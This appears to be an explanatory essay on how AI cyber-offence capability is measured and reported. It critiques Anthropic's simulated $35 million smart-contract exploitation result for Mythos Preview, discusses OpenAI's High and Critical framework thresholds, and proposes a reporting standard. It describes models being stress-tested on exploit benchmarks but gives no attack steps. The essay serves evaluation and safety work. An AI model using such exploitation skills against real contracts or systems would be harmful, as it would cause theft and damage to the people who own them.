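A threshold based on simulated revenue would work badly. Mythos Preview's $35 million is less than 0.02% of $200 billion, and no model could have taken more from the 12 contracts than they held. The threshold might also miss a model that could shut down a power grid but never stole anything.

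Thresholds based on tasks still leave a lot to judgement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the High threshold as "pretty vague" and warns that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The Critical definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI's public statements rely on tests and expert opinion instead of dollar totals. In December 2025 it said it would treat each new model as though it could reach the High capability level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 to 76 per cent in about three months. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert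 assessments. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in November, The Insider's explanation of the rating still closely followed the 2025 definition.

Anthropic likewise restricted the release of Mythos Preview on the strength of internal tests, a month before the $35 million figure came out.

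### A reporting standard

A dollar figure for an AI system's exploits would be much easier to interpret if researchers stated what it measures, gave the median and the share of the total that came from the largest items, and counted the cost of failed runs and human labour. They should also give the date of the prices they used, show how the result changes under different assumptions, and give every model the same targets and budget.

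Counting the cost of failed runs can change a dollar figure by a factor of ten. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs cost an average of $23 each. Dividing the cost of all 898 runs by the 120 successes gives $259 per success.

The table applies the standard to Mythos Preview's $35 million.

| What to report | What Cheng and colleagues provide |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Simulated revenue, before any costs |
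| Median and largest items | Neither; the average is about $2.9 million per contract |
| Failed runs and labour | No costs, though each contract allowed eight tries |
| Date of prices | Exchange rates from the day of each real attack |
| Other assumptions | Only an uncertainty range from redrawing the models |
| Same targets and budget | The same 12 contracts and eight tries for every model |

The missing computing cost probably matters little. If each of the 96 runs had cost $204, the average for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the total would have been about $20,000. The cost of finding the 12 contracts could matter far more, since $35 million would pay for only about 170,000 runs at that price. The missing median also matters, because one or two contracts may account for most of the money. Cheng and colleagues have published the test software and the list of contracts, so other researchers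 with access to the models could calculate the missing figures.

Anthropic gave its models eight tries at each of 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million at the exchange rates of the time, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. The published details are good evidence that Mythos Preview was the most skilled of those models at robbing smart contracts, but they don't establish that a thief would have made a profit or that victims would have lost another $35 million.
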